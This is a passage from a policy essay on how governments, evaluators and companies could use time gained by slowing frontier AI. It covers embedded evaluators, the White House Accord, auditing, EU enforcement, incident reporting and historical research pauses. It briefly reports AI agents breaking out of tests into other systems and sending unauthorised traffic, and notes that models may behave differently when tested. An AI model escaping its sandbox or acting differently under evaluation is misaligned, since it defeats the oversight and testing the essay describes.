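An embedded evaluator could run the third and fifth tests and keep the answers secret until the end. The tests would need to be large. If auditors found 30 out of 30 planted flaws, the evaluator could be 95% confident only that they miss fewer than about 10% of such flaws. To lower that limit to 1%, the auditors would have to find all of about 300 planted flaws. Even then, real flaws might be harder to find than planted ones.

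The second milestone is easy to fake by choosing a weak team or giving it too little access, so the evaluator should first check that the team can find known faults in older models. If a company kept releasing more capable models during the test, the team would have to start again with each one.

The results would help settle how much time is needed. If researchers reached most of these milestones within a year, while models kept getting more capable, Amodei's hope for an extra year or two would look more realistic. If they kept repairing known faults but still couldn't predict the effects of training or catch planted errors, Lifland's case for many years would be stronger.

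## What could governments and other institutions do with the time?

An extra year or two would let governments build institutions that can check AI companies' work and stop it when necessary. As of December 2026, outside evaluators work inside Anthropic, but no American law requires the company to act on what they find. The European Union can restrict the sale of a dangerous model, though it may not be able to stop a company from building one.

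A government can order a halt much faster than it can build an agency able to judge when to lift it. Judging whether a model is safe takes trained examiners, agreed tests and legal powers, and some of these depend on others. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticizes OpenAI's policy blueprint for reading like a list of duties when the most important ones require other work to be done first. For instance, companies can't publish comparable safety reports until somebody has decided what to measure.

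| Institution | Starting point | Ready to act | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety reporting system for American pilots | airliner crash, December 1974 | April 1976 | 16 months |
| Board overseeing American company auditors | Enron's bankruptcy, December 2001 | April 2003 | 16 months |
| US guidelines on recombinant DNA | scientists' call for a halt, July 1974 | June 1976 | 23 months |
| US Federal Aviation Agency | collision over the Grand Canyon, June 1956 | December 1958 | 30 months |
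| US review of risky virus research | funding pause, October 2014 | December 2017 | 38 months |
| EU enforcement powers over general-purpose AI | draft law, April 2021 | August 2026 | 64 months |

None of these was ready within a year, and half took more than two. The table probably makes the task look easier than it is, because it leaves out institutions that governments planned but never built. The aviation agency also inherited its staff from an older one, and the audit board could draw on an established profession, but AI evaluation has only a few experienced organisations.

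A private body can act faster than a government because it doesn't need a law. METR (2025) announced a programme of company-wide risk assessments in November 2025, ran a pilot with four companies the following February, and had staff working at Anthropic by August.

### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator can observe a model during training and question the people who decide what to do with it, whereas outside testers usually see only the finished model. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators and mentions early talks with Hugging Face.

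Skilled evaluators are probably scarcer than money. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Together that is at least $400 million a year, enough to pay 800 people $500,000 each. METR's assessment of Anthropic's acceleration took about half a year of one person's work, spread over a small team. A few dozen more people with the same skills could make a large difference, but training them takes time.

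Gyges (2026) concludes in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Anthropic can also end METR's access at any time.

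METR's record is some evidence that it is independent. In May, it said publicly that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and in November it disputed the company's view of its early warning threshold. Accenture might find it harder to publish criticism like this because it earns money by helping businesses adopt AI. Anthropic accepts that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess, but says there is still no settled way to pay for their work.

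Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026). Anthropic can redact confidential evidence, but METR may disclose any redactions and whether the findings depended on the missing material.

These limits hardly mattered in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their best internal models, and apart from a few exceptions that METR noted, nothing important to its conclusions was missing. But Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence from the November assessment of its research speed. Much of the difference is probably because the spring report was about whether AI agents might act against their developers, while the November assessment was about what makes AI research faster, which rivals would like to know. Redactions are therefore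 likely to be heaviest in the assessments that pacing needs most.

A regulator could receive the full evidence in confidence. The government could then act on it, but outside scientists still couldn't check the reasoning. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody can develop safety standards from judgements that outsiders can't examine. The best arrangement may be to publish evidence about dangerous behaviour by default and send details of training methods only to the regulator.

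Amodei models embedded evaluation on banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside a bank. American bank supervisors have much more power than METR. They can order changes, and a bank cannot remove them after an unwelcome report. National banks also pay compulsory fees to their federal supervisor, so they fund supervision without choosing who does it. A similar levy on AI companies would solve part of the funding problem.

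Even that power isn't always enough. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that the supervisors had not done enough to make the bank fix its problems quickly. An AI evaluator with access, independence and legal authority could also fail by waiting too long to use that authority.

Evaluators also depend on employees being willing to talk to them. In October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers for what it called a breach of trust. One of them, Tomek Korbak, reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI says the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. A clear rule about what staff may tell an evaluator would make such disputes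 less likely.

### The White House Accord

Most leading American developers have promised some form of outside review. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Under the accord, outside auditors or evaluators assess whether a company's controls work, and an independent committee of its board oversees the response to their findings.

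The Accord does not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that a company could hire the firm that designed its controls, give it a narrow task and publish a favourable report. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI audits and would gain from stricter requirements, but the Accord does leave this loophole open. One company could therefore keep its promise with almost no scrutiny while another was examined thoroughly.

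Nobody outside a company can use the Accord to stop that company. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president presented the agreement as an alternative to regulation, although Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering giving it legal force. Making the Accord binding, with minimum qualifications for auditors, would be one of the quickest ways to use the time, because the companies have already accepted the outline.

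### Licensed testers and auditors

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes mandatory tests for models trained with more than a set amount of compute. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other dangers arrive sooner. A government agency could run them, or it could license and inspect private testers, an approach called regulatory markets.

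In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) treats such markets as part of the legal infrastructure that governments need before they can write good rules. Hadfield also proposes a register of frontier models. A government can set one up without deciding how dangerous the models are, and inspectors need it to know whom to inspect.

Private testers could become too lenient if companies chose and paid them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid rating agencies to grade their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave high grades to many that later failed. In aviation, which Amodei takes as a model, the Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX before two crashes killed 346 people. A regulator could reduce this risk by assigning testers itself and regularly repeating a sample of their work.

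Cotra thinks much of the talk about auditing is premature. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, and companies rarely make safety claims precise enough to audit. This objection applies less to factual questions, such as whether a company kept to a waiting period.

Audits also have to keep up with development. Desai describes a new commercial service that retests AI agents every three months. Anthropic was releasing a model about every 29 days in early 2026, so it could release three between tests. Testers would need to start work during training, as embedded evaluators do, or the company would have to wait for the results.

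### The power to stop a company

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their providers. Fines can reach 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). Based on its third-quarter revenue, Anthropic's largest possible fine would be about $2 billion.

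These powers are weaker against a model that a company keeps for its own research. Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as December, over agents that broke out of tests and into other systems. Some lawyers argue that the law's research exemption covers such testing, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026). If they are right, the EU can act only once a company wants to sell the model.

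The United States has stopped releases without a law designed for the purpose. Fortune (2026) reported that Trump called off signing an early version of an executive order on reviewing new models because he feared it would hinder America's lead. The final order made the reviews voluntary. Yet on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which stayed offline until 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as a licensing system in practice. The advocacy group ARI complains that officials regularly hold back models "based on unspecified criteria".

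This shows that a government can act within days. But a company can't prepare for a test whose standard it doesn't know, and the public can't tell whether officials are blocking dangerous models or punishing companies they dislike.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei called for the government to have the power to block deployment. The principles he published in November would also let it block internal training and use, under a defined procedure that guards against arbitrary decisions. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that companies would also have to assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using one internally. The other principles would require embedded evaluators, prevent full recursive self-improvement and moderate the industry's rate of progress. ARI warns that principles alone rarely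 make usable legislation. Congress would still have to decide, for example, what risk is unacceptable and how quickly a company could appeal.

Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that Trump would veto AI regulation, while Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thought Republicans might now cooperate. Amodei writes that Congress can take several years to act. A year gained by slowing AI progress could easily pass before a new federal agency had hired anyone.

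States have acted sooner than the federal government. Amodei says Anthropic supported transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois, and wants any federal law to set minimum requirements that states can exceed. An article on the legal site Lawfare objects that companies train one model for the whole country, so a single state's rule on training would bind everyone. That is a good reason for one federal rule on training, but it does little to justify removing state rules before the federal rule exists. Mowshowitz would let federal law override state rules on frontier AI only on the specific matters that the federal law already covers.

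### Who may refuse?

Power on paper is useless if nobody is willing to use it. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, argue that companies build AI and decide what to do with it, evaluators can warn but not stop them, and governments can act only within their borders. They ask every developer to answer three questions in public:

- Who inside the organisation can say no, and who answers for saying yes?
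- Who outside it checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree?
- What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it?

A good answer includes a person's name, a date, a measurable number and whether anyone has used or tested the power to stop. Rosenbacke and colleagues also want companies to publish how long they take to build a model and how long outsiders take to check one. Suppose a company finishes a better model every four weeks, while its only outside team takes six weeks to check each one. After a year, the company has built 13 models and the team has checked eight. Publishing both figures would show that the company needs more evaluators or fewer models.

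A company can publish its answers next week without anyone else's agreement. A contract could later give an outsider the power to stop it, and a law could make that power permanent. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that banking supervision likewise began as an agreement among banks and became law only later. The researchers examined fifty older safeguards and found that almost all started as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for others.

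Publication has a weakness, since a company can name someone who will never refuse. Conversely, a person who will take sole blame for an accident may refuse everything, like a surgeon who keeps their death rate down by turning away the sickest patients. Rosenbacke and colleagues would therefore judge decision-makers on whether they disclosed the evidence and answered warnings in writing, rather than on outcomes. They consider the number of decisions that changed after a challenge more informative than the number of times someone stopped a project.

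### Incident reporting

Some OpenAI engineers noticed unauthorised traffic from the company's agents in May 2026. They didn't understand its wider significance until an audit in July, according to a UN scientific panel that Rosenbacke and colleagues cite. Engineers at another company might have recognised the pattern if they had heard about it.

A plane crash in December 1974 showed why companies need to share reports of near misses. An airliner descended too early on its way into Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake. United warned its own pilots, but other airlines did not hear about it. NASA opened a confidential reporting system 16 months after the crash. Pilots send reports to NASA because it has no power to take away their licences.

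California's law already requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. But its definition of a loss-of-control incident requires death or injury, so a break-in that hurts nobody would have to qualify in some other way. Amodei proposes prompt federal reporting of serious incidents. A system that also collected near misses would be more useful for prevention. Companies would probably report more near misses to a body that cannot block their models, so the government should keep that body separate from the agency with that power.

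### Preparing for economic disruption

Governments can't assume that a safety rule that paces AI progress will also give workers more time to adapt. Customers may use chips freed by a compute cap to automate jobs sooner, and a waiting period for research won't necessarily delay public releases.

The evidence on how AI affects jobs is still mixed. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young* that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Amodei wants governments to collect better data first, and to prepare measures such as training grants and tax incentives for keeping staff. Another measure is wage insurance, which compensates people who have to take a lower-paid job. If it covered half the loss, someone whose annual pay fell from $60,000 to $40,000 would receive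 $10,000. For large and lasting job losses, Amodei suggests long-term income support.

Governments need to prepare payment systems in advance, even when the money is available. When Congress increased unemployment benefits in March 2020, it gave every recipient the same extra $600 a week, partly because many states' computers could not calculate a percentage of each person's former wage. Some people received more than they had earned at work. Governments could build and test better systems before knowing how many people will need them.

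Regulators could also prepare for faster medical research, which would reduce the downside of pacing. Amodei writes that approval of a new drug typically takes seven to eight years. Regulators could decide now what evidence they would need to accept a computer simulation in place of an animal test or part of a clinical trial.

### Two pauses in biology

In July 1974 a group of leading biologists asked colleagues worldwide to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They feared, for example, that bacteria carrying genes from tumour viruses could spread cancer. The halt lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work under precautions that matched the danger of each experiment. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued detailed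 guidelines in June 1976.

The biologists used this time well. They knew which experiments they were postponing, had a date for the meeting, and left it with rules laboratories could follow. Researchers bred a weakened bacterium that could hardly survive outside a laboratory. When later experiments showed less danger than people had feared, the NIH relaxed its guidelines.

AI developers are in a harder position than the biologists were. Most of the biologists depended on public grants, so the NIH could enforce its guidelines by withholding money, and no company had committed hundreds of billions of dollars to the postponed experiments. Researchers could also directly test the main safety measure, a weakened bacterium, whereas an AI model might behave differently because someone is testing it.

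The second pause was less productive. In October 2014, after several accidents at government laboratories, the US government stopped new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. An advisory board held public meetings, and consultants wrote a risk assessment of about a thousand pages. The pause ended in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services introduced a special review for such experiments.

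Three years of work produced a review that covered only research the department was considering funding, and only a handful of projects went through it in the first few years. In January 2023 the same advisory board recommended a much broader system. The government announced one in 2024, and a new administration ordered its replacement in 2025.

The length of a pause doesn't determine what it achieves. The virus researchers disagreed about how to estimate the chance of a rare pandemic, and more meetings did not settle the disagreement. Disagreement about AI takeover is similar. The funding pause also did not cover privately funded or foreign work. Frontier AI companies mostly pay for their own research, so a government that wanted to pace them would need a means of control other than withholding funding.

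### Public deliberation and political pressure

In the AP-NORC poll *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), 64% of American adults said so. This supports slowing down in general but doesn't show which risks people would accept or what benefits they would give up. Microsoft opened a draft code of conduct for its models to six weeks of public comment in September, but companies and campaigners have much more time to respond than most people do.

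When Harvard planned a laboratory for recombinant DNA research in 1976, the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, temporarily halted the riskier experiments and asked a board of residents to study the matter. The residents questioned scientists on both sides for several months. In early 1977 they recommended allowing the research with safeguards stricter than the federal ones, and the city made their recommendation law. National governments could use similar panels to decide how much delay is acceptable for a given reduction in risk. Such panels would be less suited to judging whether a particular safety test works.

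The most serious objection to buying time for institutions is that they usually act under pressure. The aviation agency, the pilots' reporting system and the audit board were all set up after disasters. If pacing prevents a frightening incident, it may also remove politicians' reason to act, and the extra year may produce nothing.

The history of the aviation agency suggests that officials who prepare detailed bills, recruit examiners and test procedures during a quiet period can move much faster when the pressure returns. After the Grand Canyon collision, a presidential adviser recommended a single independent aviation agency in 1957. Congress had not created it when two more collisions occurred in the spring of 1958, but legislators had a plan ready and passed the law by August.

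Rules written early may go out of date. Another article on Lawfare gives the example of laws that apply above a fixed amount of compute, which soon cover many more models than legislators intended. *Radical Optionality* warns that governments may lock in bad rules by acting too early or lose the chance to act by waiting too long. Registers, trained staff and a tested procedure for stopping a company would stay useful under many different rules, so they are safer investments than detailed technical limits.

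### Milestones

The number of new institutes or signatures on an accord would say little about whether governments had used the time well. Better evidence would come from things that institutions can't do, or haven't shown they can do, in December 2026:

1. A regulator has a complete list of the companies training frontier models and has checked their compute records.
2. Two teams of evaluators test the same unreleased model separately and reach similar conclusions about its dangers.
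3. An evaluator gives a regulator an unredacted report that a company disputes, and the regulator makes the company change its plans or explains publicly why it didn't.
4. An agency orders a frontier company, in an unannounced drill, to stop a training run and every copy of an internal model, and evaluators confirm how long this takes.
5. One company reports a near miss, and within a month the others confirm that they have looked for the same weakness.
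6. A government pays wage insurance accurately to several thousand people in a trial and shows that it could expand the system within weeks.

Companies and evaluators could reach the second and fifth milestones by agreement within a year, and could practise the fourth without waiting for a law. Congress or another legislature would probably have to act before a regulator could reach the third. The third is also the hardest to fake, because a company has to give way on something it wanted. If no evaluator changed a company's plans during a year of pacing, it would mean that either the companies had made no serious mistakes or nobody could correct them.
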